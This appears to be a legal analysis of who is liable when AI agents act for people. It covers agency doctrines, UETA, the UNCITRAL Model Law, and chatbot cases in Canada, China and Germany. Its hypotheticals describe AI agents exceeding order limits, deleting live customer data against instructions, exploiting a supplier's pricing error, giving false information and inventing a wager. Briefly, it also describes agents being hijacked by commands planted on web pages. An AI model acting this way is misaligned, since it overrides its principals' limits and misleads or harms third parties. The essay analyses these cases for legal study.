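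When an AI agent places an order for a firm, the supplier may see only a login. Patel warns that activity on a linked account does not prove that its owner intended a particular purchase. The owner's intention matters for actual authority, but apparent authority does not require it. If the firm opened a trade account and arranged for orders to go through it, the supplier could reasonably treat a routine order from the account as authorised. The supplier should still call the firm to confirm an unusual order, such as one for 15,000 chairs.

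Mik (2026) raises a more basic objection in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of an article by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement. DeMott regards AI agents as instrumentalities, but suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to third parties as though it could act on that person's behalf. Mik replies that apparent authority requires the third party to perceive a principal and a separate agent. A shopper who uses a bot on Amazon's website probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon and has no belief about the bot's authority. Mik adds that if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway and the doctrine is unnecessary.

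The objection is strong for a shop's chatbot or an order that arrives through a login, but weaker when a firm introduces its AI agent by name and describes the agent's job. Even in the login case, it would be odd if the firm could avoid being bound because the supplier did not know an agent was involved. Section 2.06 of the Restatement covers the reverse situation, in which the third party does not know there is a principal. The hidden principal cannot rely on secret instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the third party would otherwise have reasonably expected. The same reasoning should apply to a hidden agent. When the supplier's own software accepts the order, there may be no one at the supplier who held any belief about it, and a court would have to ask what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from the same information.

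A disclaimer helps only if it changes what a reasonable person would believe. "AI can make mistakes" tells customers that some answers may be wrong, but not which ones. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let companies escape liability with standard wording like this while they present the chatbot as an official channel. A business that wants to limit its agent's apparent authority should tell third parties about the specific limit, for example that discounts above 20% are invalid until an employee confirms them. Such a notice helps only if the customer sees it before relying on the offer.

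### Estoppel

The supplier may be able to recover through *estoppel* even if the firm never gave any sign that the agent had authority. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, the firm can be liable if it carelessly or intentionally caused the supplier to believe that the transaction was on the firm's account. It can also be liable if it knew about the mistaken belief, and that others might act on it, but did not take reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the supplier must have had good reason to rely on the belief and must have changed its position to its detriment.

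Suppose the AI agent finds a new supplier on its own and orders 150 made-to-order chairs in the firm's name. The supplier emails the office manager to confirm the number and says it will start cutting the wood on Monday. She sees the mistake and does nothing. The supplier makes the chairs and can probably hold the firm liable. If she had pointed out the mistake on Friday, the supplier would not yet have suffered any loss and would have had no estoppel claim.

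The case becomes harder if the supplier's email goes to an inbox that only the AI agent monitors. The supplier could argue that the firm received the message and is responsible for how it handles its own mail. It could also argue that the firm was careless to let software send orders in its name with no working limit on their size. These arguments are plausible because AI agents are known to ignore explicit instructions, and a cap on order size is a fairly obvious precaution. A firm that had set a cap and tested it would have a better defence.

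### Ratification

A principal can also accept an unauthorised contract afterwards. Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines *ratification* as affirming another's earlier act, which then has effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The firm could ratify expressly, by telling the supplier that it will take all 150 chairs, or by conduct. The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), part of the state's civil code, provides that a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by knowingly accepting its benefit.

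If the office manager reads the invoice, realises that 50 chairs are extra and puts them in the meeting rooms, the firm owes the full $28,500. The Restatement does not allow partial ratification of a single transaction, which protects a supplier that may have offered $190 a chair only because the order was for 150. If she wants only 100 chairs at that price, she needs the supplier's agreement or a separate argument that the order was partly within the agent's authority. She also needs to decide promptly, because she cannot ratify the order once the supplier has withdrawn.

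Ratification is limited mainly by what the principal knew. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all the relevant events. The Restatement is somewhat less favorable to the principal. Under section 4.06, a principal who did not know the material facts can escape a ratification only if she did not realize that she lacked them. An office manager who approves a month of AI purchases without opening the list knows that she has not read it, so under the Restatement she may have accepted the risk of what it contains.

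Automation makes it less clear whether anyone at the firm has made a decision. Suppose a second program matches the delivery to the order and pays the $28,500, while employees unpack the chairs without knowing about the limit. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, this would probably not be ratification, because nobody at the firm made a conscious decision. The supplier might answer that a principal normally has notice of important facts that her agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI agents could simplify litigation. Mik urges caution, because the rule was developed for human knowledge, and the contents of a model's weights are difficult to extract. An invoice in the firm's payment system is easier to find, but treating its receipt as a decision to keep the chairs would greatly extend the concept of ratification.

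Ratification also requires an act that the principal can ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case in which a company sent an unlawful text-message advertisement and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court rejected the argument because the sender was not their agent. The chair order would meet this requirement if a court accepted the AI as an agent, since it placed the order in the firm's name. If the court treated the AI as a tool, the order would have been the firm's own from the start, so the firm would have nothing to ratify.

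A business may honour a commitment its software made by mistake without asking whether the law requires it to. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI system quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### Who bears the $9,500?

The doctrines above determine whether the supplier can make the firm pay. If the buyer were human, whichever of them lost would then have a claim against the buyer.

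If the firm is liable because the agent had apparent authority, it must pay $28,500. If it then resells the 50 extra chairs for $120 each, it gets back $6,000 of the $9,500 they cost and loses $3,500. The firm could claim that $3,500 from a human buyer, who would have broken her duty under section 8.09 to act only within her actual authority, but it has no such claim against an AI agent.

Suppose none of the four doctrines applies to the extra chairs. The firm accepts 100 at the agreed price and sends back 50, which the supplier resells for $170 each. The supplier has lost $1,000, plus the cost of transport. If the buyer were human, the supplier could rely on the *implied warranty of authority* in section 6.10. A person who claims to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises that she has the power to do so, and she must compensate the third party if she does not. The compensation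 can include the third party's expected profit from the deal. Ham explains in *Agent Liability to Third Party* that this claim is separate from the contract and does not require proof of reliance. The claim would fail if the supplier knew that the buyer lacked authority, or if the buyer had made clear that she was not promising anything.

The Florida District Court of Appeal (1970) applied an earlier version of this rule to a document that described the Florida Thoroughbred Council as signing for the State Racing Commission. The trial court had dismissed the claim against the council, but the appeals court disagreed, because someone who purports to contract for another without the power to bind them can be personally liable. When an AI agent sends the order, nobody is in the council's position, because the software cannot make the implied promise or pay damages for breaking it.

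The two claims cover different cases. If the agent had the power to bind the firm, the supplier can enforce the contract and doesn't need the warranty, while the firm has a claim against the agent. If the agent lacked that power, the warranty protects the supplier. Neither claim is available against an AI agent, so the loss stays with the party that bears it under the authority rules. The line between apparent authority and no authority therefore matters more for AI agents than for human ones.

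In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2001) compares unwanted contracts to accidents and suggests placing the loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which is one way to decide where that line should fall. For the chairs, that was probably the firm, which could have blocked any order above 100. If the agent had ordered 15,000 chairs for a small office, it would have been the supplier, since one phone call would have exposed the mistake. Sometimes the developer may have been able to prevent the loss most cheaply, for example by fixing a known fault in how the agent handles quantities. But the rules of authority can place the loss only on the firm or the supplier, so the firm would need a separate claim to recover anything from the developer.

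A claim against the human agent may be worth little. A junior buyer may not have $3,500, and her employer may prefer to warn her rather than sue. The claim matters more when the agent is a brokerage or a purchasing company with assets and insurance.

Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who conceals her principal's identity, or the fact that she has one, becomes a party to the contract herself. A supplier that cannot find the principal can then sue the agent. The supplier cannot sue an AI agent, so if one orders chairs without saying for whom, the supplier has to work out who was using it, perhaps from a payment record or an account that the provider controls.

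The gap is smaller when a company is the user's legal agent, as LitAI is for its author. A purchasing company that ordered the chairs through an AI agent would warrant to the supplier that it had authority, and it would have to compensate the firm if it exceeded the firm's instructions. A firm that runs the software itself has no such company to sue.

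## What do statutes and courts say about bargains and promises made by software?

A court hearing the dispute over the 150 chairs may never have to decide whether the AI agent had authority to order them. Most American states have a statute that treats a program's actions as those of the person who uses it, which lawyers call *attribution*. The supplier then has to prove whose software placed the order, and the 100-chair limit that the firm gave its AI agent is irrelevant to that question.

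### Electronic agents in American statutes

The main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for American states to adopt, completed it in 1999. Forty-nine states have enacted it, and New York has its own statute. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from how they behave.

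UETA defines an *electronic agent* as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. The name is misleading because the drafters' official comments, like the Restatement's, treat such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, as when a shopper clicks "buy" on a website. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act, and the other side may prove this in any manner, for instance by showing that a login procedure worked. According to the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent.

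The chair order is therefore the firm's order. Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, so the firm can still plead mistake.

Section 10 contains two rules on errors. Suppose the firm and the supplier had agreed that the supplier's system would request confirmation of any order above 100 chairs, and the supplier skipped the check. The firm could avoid the order because it followed the agreed procedure. The other rule protects individuals. A shopper who types 100 when she means 10 can avoid the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The shop's terms cannot remove this protection. For every other error, section 10 leaves the outcome to the parties' contract and the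 ordinary law of mistake.

The rule for individuals is poorly suited to a shopper who buys through an AI agent. It covers an error "made by the individual", and if her agent orders 100 bottles of wine instead of 10, she has made no error herself. A court that read the words strictly would hold her to the order, even though she could have avoided it if she had mistyped the number herself. A more generous court could reason that the agent's errors count as hers if its acts do.

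The federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, prevents anyone from defeating a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase. In a state that has adopted UETA, the natural way to decide attribution is to apply section 9. Elsewhere, a lawyer for the firm could argue that an order outside the agent's instructions is not attributable to the firm, which would make authority relevant again. That argument would be difficult, because the federal definition of an electronic agent does not mention authority either. The attribution condition matters more when the software belonged to someone else, such as an impostor ordering in the firm's name.

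UETA's drafters had rule-following programs in mind, but they foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A language model probably fits the existing definition, since the test is whether the program acts without human review. An agent hijacked by a stranger is a harder case. If a thief steals a firm's password and orders chairs, the order is not the firm's act. But if the thief plants a command on a web page, and the firm's own AI agent reads it and places the order, the thief has worked through the firm's tool. On the drafters' reasoning, the firm probably bears the risk of such an order.

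### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers legislatures a similar scheme. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the text in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will.

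Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. The contract can still fail for another reason, such as a clause that required a human signature.

Article 7 sets out how to decide whose action it was. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform. If they have not, a court attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. According to the official guide to the Model Law, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits, what the contract is for and what is customary in the trade. It does not have to find that this person knew what the system was doing.

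These factors matter because the company that runs a system is often not the one using it to buy something. If the firm orders chairs through an agent hosted by a software company, the order is most likely the firm's, because the firm set the task and receives the chairs. The firm keeps any claim it has against the host. Agency law still applies when a purchasing company uses software for a client. A court attributes the order to the company, then applies the ordinary agency rules to decide whether the company has bound the client.

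Under Article 7, a court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system produces, but it makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if that other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

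For the chairs, the results are much the same as under apparent authority. The firm must pay for 150, because the second condition fails, but it has a good chance of avoiding an order for 15,000. Article 8 reaches these results without the fiction of a principal and agent, and it also covers programming errors, transmission faults and interference by outsiders. It might therefore protect the firm whose agent was hijacked, if the order looked strange enough.

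Some negotiators thought Article 8 unnecessary, or even harmful if it disturbed national contract law. As a compromise, UNCITRAL printed the whole article in square brackets, so a state can adopt the Model Law without the exception. Businesses in a state that does so would have to rely on its existing law of mistake.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expect legislation to take time because parliaments have other priorities. They are drafting clauses that businesses can put in their contracts in the meantime. The clauses are a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes legal reforms. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved.

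Much depends on the word "unexpected", which the draft defines in three alternative ways. An outcome could be unexpected because it falls outside the limits written in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it from such a system, or because it departs from the settings that the user chose. The order for 150 chairs is unexpected under the third definition, since the firm had set a limit of 100. It is unexpected under the first only if the firm and the supplier had put that limit in their contract. The third definition would let the firm's private instructions count against a supplier who never saw them, which is the result that apparent authority exists to prevent. A supplier would therefore be unwise to accept that definition without being told what the settings are.

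Other draft clauses reduce this danger. Each party can warrant that it has set up its system to match limits stated in the contract. The parties can also list the systems that each may use. Under one option, a business that uses an unlisted system bears the legal effects of whatever that system does, must compensate the other side for its losses and cannot plead that an outcome was unexpected.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

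UETA and the Model Law both leave many errors to the law of mistake, which judges developed for people who talk or write to each other. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply that law to a bargain made by programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. B2C2, another market-maker there, used fully automated trading. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The number of open orders on the exchange gradually fell.

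Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine to trade against bitcoin. The exchange's software valued their positions using the thin list, calculated that their collateral had fallen too low, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that it would always have a figure to work from even if the list was empty.

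On 19 April the exchange matched 13 trades at or just below 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside on grounds of fairness if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But the trades took place between computers, and nobody at B2C2 knew of them until the next morning.

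Four of the five judges held that what mattered was the programmer's knowledge. They would consider what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed, so a trader who discovers a fault and lets his software keep exploiting it gets no protection. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Boonen was not acting to take advantage, since the trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about the circumstances, not a term of the contract, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, and the court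 left damages for a later stage.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it odd to test Boonen's knowledge at a time before anyone could know what the market would look like on the day of the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning the actual circumstances. B2C2's own reaction made the answer clear, since Boonen emailed Quoine the morning after the trades under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that traders who use them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

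The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, and that a court should not add one. This is persuasive for a busy exchange, because undoing one sale can unsettle the sales that follow it, and B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that relief would be discretionary, so a judge could refuse it where an innocent buyer had acquired the coins. His approach makes the outcome harder to predict, but the majority's left B2C2 with a claim to an enormous windfall that Boonen had recognised as an error as soon as he saw it.

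### What a chatbot tells a customer

In *Quoine* both sides accepted that the programs' offers were their users' offers. Companies have disputed even that when a chatbot said something false.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

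The tribunal treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money by doing so. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

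*Moffatt* was decided as a case of misrepresentation, although commentators often cite it as though it showed that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. Rivers never considered apparent authority and did not hold that Air Canada had promised a refund. The distinction can affect damages, because a claimant who sues on a promise gets what the promise was worth, while one who sues for misrepresentation is put back where she would have been without it. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the discount, so a strict calculation would have compared the trip with no trip. Rivers instead awarded the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, which is about what enforcing the promise would have produced. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a government's chatbot raises further questions of public law.

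A Chinese court ruled on whether a chatbot had made a binding promise. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose AI application to research universities for a sibling, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong, and recommended that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*.

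The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It released a summary but not the judgment. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The court held that the AI could not make a promise of its own because it is not a legal person. It also held that the promise was not the provider's, because the application was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the provider had used it to communicate an intention to pay. Finally, the court found that Liang could not reasonably have relied on such a statement, because these systems are known to be unpredictable.

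Liang's claim over the false information also failed. Sixth Tone reports that the court classed the AI's output as a service rather than a product, so a user must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. According to CTILS, the provider had displayed clear warnings and used the accuracy measures common in the industry. The court would expect more of a provider in fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

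The German case concerned Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its website had a chatbot that answered questions and took bookings. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. In later answers it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

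Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decided its answers, and that a contractor had built it using only accurate material from the website. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court still treated the answers as the conduct of the business that used the chatbot. The judges saw the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers, over which Aesthetify had enough control. The best evidence of this control came after the association complained, when Aesthetify had a new instruction and a keyword filter added and the false answers stopped.

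The court also rejected the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. It reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted it. It ordered the company to stop or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It did not decide whether a company is liable for a false statement that a user has provoked with leading questions. According to CMS, the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had given permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

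Rivers and the courts in Hangzhou and Hamm all started from the position that software is not a legal person. In Canada and Germany this counted against the company, because the chatbot's words then had to be the company's own. In China it helped the provider, because the promise of money then had to come from the provider itself, and nobody could show that the provider had meant to make it.

The legal claims differed, which is part of the explanation. The German association wanted only to stop a misleading practice, so it did not have to prove that anyone had relied on the false answers or lost money. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and could show his loss in dollars. Liang wanted a court to enforce a promise, which requires an intention to be bound, or at least what a reasonable person would take to be one.

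The chatbots also had different purposes. Air Canada and Aesthetify had put theirs on their websites to answer questions about their own services, such as refunds or a doctor's qualifications. Liang's application answered questions on any subject, and offering wagers was not part of its provider's business. If Air Canada's chatbot had offered Moffatt C$20,000 for finding an error, a Canadian court would probably have refused to enforce that too. If Liang had asked the provider's chatbot what a subscription cost, the provider could have been held to the answer under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, because it would have been using the software to communicate its own terms.

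Article 8 of the Model Law would give a similar result in Liang's case, even if a court attributed the offer of 100,000 yuan to the provider. The provider could not reasonably have expected the offer, and Liang should have known that.

### Mistake when nobody foresaw the output

The majority in *Quoine* stressed that B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They reasoned that such a program does what its programmer told it to do, so a court can find out why it made an offer by examining the programmer's state of mind. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

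Determinism is not quite the right test. A developer can set a language model to give the same or nearly the same answer each time it receives the same text, but its engineers still could not predict its answer to a new question. Boonen could explain the figure of 10 bitcoin because he had typed it, whereas no engineer at an AI company could explain that way why an agent offered a particular price for chairs.

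Suppose a supplier's website lists $190 chairs at $1.90 by mistake. A buyer's AI agent, told to find 100 chairs at a good price, immediately orders them for $190 in total. A human buyer would have noticed the error, and the supplier could have escaped the contract. Under the majority's test, it is hard to find a person whose knowledge could count in place of a human buyer's. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the order, and the office manager wrote only "find a good price". Neither set out to exploit mistakes, so the sale would probably stand. It would stand even if the agent had logged "probably a pricing error, order before they fix it", unless someone at the buyer's firm had seen that line in time.

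The majority's test still works when the person giving the instructions has a bad motive. If the office manager had told the agent to hunt for pricing errors and buy before anyone noticed, a court could treat her as the programmer and find that she meant to profit from mistakes. But few people will write such an instruction, and an agent told to get the lowest price may behave the same way without being told to.

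A court could instead treat the contents of the agent's log as the firm's knowledge. That would cover the $1.90 order, but the result would depend on whether the model happened to write that the price looked wrong, and on whether the text reflected how it had chosen the chairs. Mance's question is easier to answer, because any reasonable buyer who saw chairs listed at one per cent of their usual price would have suspected an error. The second condition of Article 8 is similar, because it covers what the other party knew or should have known. For language models, this objective approach seems better than looking for a programmer's intention, at least in ordinary sales, where goods are not resold several times in quick succession.

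Legislatures have not settled how to determine a party's state of mind when software acts for it. UNCITRAL's negotiators considered a rule on this, and one suggestion was to infer the party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. They dropped the idea because national laws and circumstances vary too much, and left the matter to judges.

The firm with 50 extra chairs has a different problem because its own agent made the mistake. According to the second Restatement of Contracts (1981), American law lets a party escape a contract over its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake matters enough. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The supplier of the 150 chairs knew nothing of the mistake, and making the firm pay the market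 price for ordinary furniture is hardly unconscionable.

Even if the order were stranger, the supplier could argue that the firm bore the risk of the mistake. A party bears that risk if it knew that its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A firm that lets an AI agent buy furniture without checking its orders knows that it has not seen them, and it probably also knows that such agents sometimes ignore limits. The first condition of Article 8 raises the same difficulty, because as these failures become better known, it becomes harder to say that nobody could reasonably have expected one. A court could avoid this by asking whether the particular error could reasonably have been expected. Anyone who uses an AI agent can expect it to get a quantity wrong sometimes, but that does not mean that a small office should have expected an order for 15,000 chairs.

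## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm outside its instructions?

A company that stores files for photographers tells its AI agent to delete the files of customers who have closed their accounts. The agent also deletes the archive of a wedding photographer whose account is open and paid for. Nobody can recover the files, and she loses $40,000 in refunds and repeat shoots. The example is realistic, since AI agents have deleted live company data after their users told them not to. The rules on authority and mistake determine who must honour a bargain, but the photographer never agreed to this deletion, so she would rely mainly on the law of *torts*. Torts are wrongs, such as carelessness or fraud, for which a court can award compensation.

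If a human employee had carelessly wiped the archive, the photographer could have sued both the employee and the storage company. Software cannot pay damages for a tort, just as it cannot give a supplier a warranty of authority. The remaining possible defendants are the storage company, which deployed the agent, and the developer that built it.

### When a principal is liable for an agent's wrong

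Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a harmful act that she authorised or later ratified, if the act was a tort by the agent or would have been a tort had the principal done it. The second alternative suits software because it does not require the agent to have committed a tort. If the storage company had told its AI agent to delete a rival's files, it would be liable as if its director had deleted them. A vague instruction could also make it liable. If it had written "free up a third of our storage by Friday, whatever it takes", a court might find that it had authorised the agent to delete active accounts. But it wrote "closed accounts", so the photographer needs another ground for holding the company liable.

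Employers are often liable even for acts they have forbidden. The American Law Institute's Section 7.07 makes an employer liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This is *vicarious liability*, which requires no fault by the employer. An employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how she does the work, so the rule does not usually cover independent contractors. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had told its drivers not to. The company still had to pay, because he was doing his job when he did it. A clerk who deleted the wrong archive would also have disobeyed her instructions while doing her job.

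Employers are traditionally not liable for harm an employee causes while on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834. The Restatement places an independent course of conduct outside the scope of employment if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. The Arizona court in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate* used much the same test for an employee who drove carelessly while working away from home. Motive can decide such cases. In a trial recounted by the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, an employee had used a racial slur, and the trial judge found the employer not liable because the employee had not been trying to serve it. California puts less weight on motive. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, some courts there ask whether the act was part of the employee's duties or whether the employer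 could reasonably have foreseen the misconduct.

A motive test works badly for software. An AI agent has no personal business, so one could argue that everything it does is for its employer, or that it has no purposes at all and the test can't be applied. The closest equivalent to a frolic is when a stranger hijacks the agent with commands hidden on a web page, since its actions then serve the stranger. California's foreseeability test is easier to apply. A company can foresee that an agent allowed to read the open web may be hijacked, and that one allowed to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones.

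Vicarious liability has a more basic problem with software. Section 7.07 makes an employer liable only for a tort by an employee, and the Restatement treats employees as agents and agents as persons. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software owes no legal duties. When a program deletes the archive, there is therefore no tort for which the employer can be vicariously liable, unless the law sets a standard of conduct for the program and treats a failure to meet it as a wrong.

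Section 7.08 raises the same difficulty for false statements. It makes a principal liable when an agent, whatever its motive, uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort while dealing with a third party. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a law firm liable after its clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him. Suppose the storage company's AI support agent had told the photographer that her files were backed up in three places, and she had then wiped her own hard drive. Fraud requires a speaker who knows the statement is false or does not care whether it is true, and it is doubtful that software can be such a speaker.

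Courts have avoided this problem by treating a chatbot's words as the company's own, as in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that a German court did the same in June 2026 with Google's AI search summaries. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users can check them.

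The photographer would have less trouble with section 7.05, which makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this rule to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A company is negligent in selecting an agent if it puts the agent to work without reasonable checks on how it operates. The company must then supervise the agent more closely when the risk is greater. Gabison and Xian would expect more oversight of an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials than of one that books a holiday.

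For the storage company, reasonable care would probably include testing the agent on copies of files and keeping a backup. It might also include requiring a person to approve large deletions, though approval does little good if an employee has to click "yes" 400 times a day. Some American courts allow a claim for negligent supervision only if the employee committed a tort, which would raise the difficulty with section 7.07 again. The photographer could avoid that difficulty by suing for ordinary negligence, as she might sue a company that ran a dangerous machine without a guard.

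Section 7.06 concerns duties that a principal cannot delegate. Someone whom a contract or other law requires to protect another person remains liable if she hands the task to somebody else, "whether or not the delegate is an agent". In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for a crash after her brakes failed, although the garage that had repaired them was at fault. If the storage company had a legal duty to take care of its customers' files, it could not escape that duty by assigning the work to an AI agent. A court could ask whether the files had received the care the company owed, without deciding whether the agent had committed a tort. Section 7.06 is the best basis in the Restatement for a claim by someone harmed by software, but it covers only people to whom the principal owes such a duty. A stranger whom the agent defames, for example, would usually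 need a different basis.

### Holding software to an objective standard

The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour could supply the missing standard of conduct, because they compare a person's actions with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires proof that a human defendant acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law holds people to a higher standard than reasonable care, as it does trustees, a company that uses AI for the work would have to meet that standard too.

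It is unclear whether a court should judge the agent's conduct or the company's. Suppose the storage company chose a good agent, tested it and monitored it sensibly, but the agent still made a deletion that would have been careless if a clerk had made it. The company would be liable if the court compared the agent with a reasonable clerk, but not if the court considered only the company's own care, even though the company would have been liable for the same mistake by a clerk. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI should not lower the standard of care, which favours comparing the agent with a clerk. Yet when they discuss a language model that attributes invented crimes to a real person, they reject a comparison with a careless journalist. They instead compare the model to a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers were negligent.

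Only the comparison with a clerk preserves vicarious liability, because an employer pays for the harm a careless employee causes, however well it chose and supervised her. One objection is that software makes different mistakes from people, and it may seem harsh to make a company pay for a mistake no person would have made when the software has made its customers safer overall. Suppose clerks would carelessly wipe ten archives a year and an AI agent wipes four, including one that no clerk would have touched. The company would pay for four archives instead of ten, so it would still have good reason to use the agent.

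Another objection is that objective standards deter lawful and valuable conduct. American defamation law gives extra protection to statements about public figures for this reason. Ayres and Balkin reply that this protection exists for human liberty, and that a program has no liberty and does not censor itself out of fear. That is true of the program, but its developers can be deterred. A developer that could be sued for every false sentence about a politician may train its model to refuse questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin consider the audience's interests and answer that the law does not excuse a malicious defamer because people wanted to listen. This answer is weaker when the developer was only negligent, though they note that a negligence standard can adapt as the technology changes.

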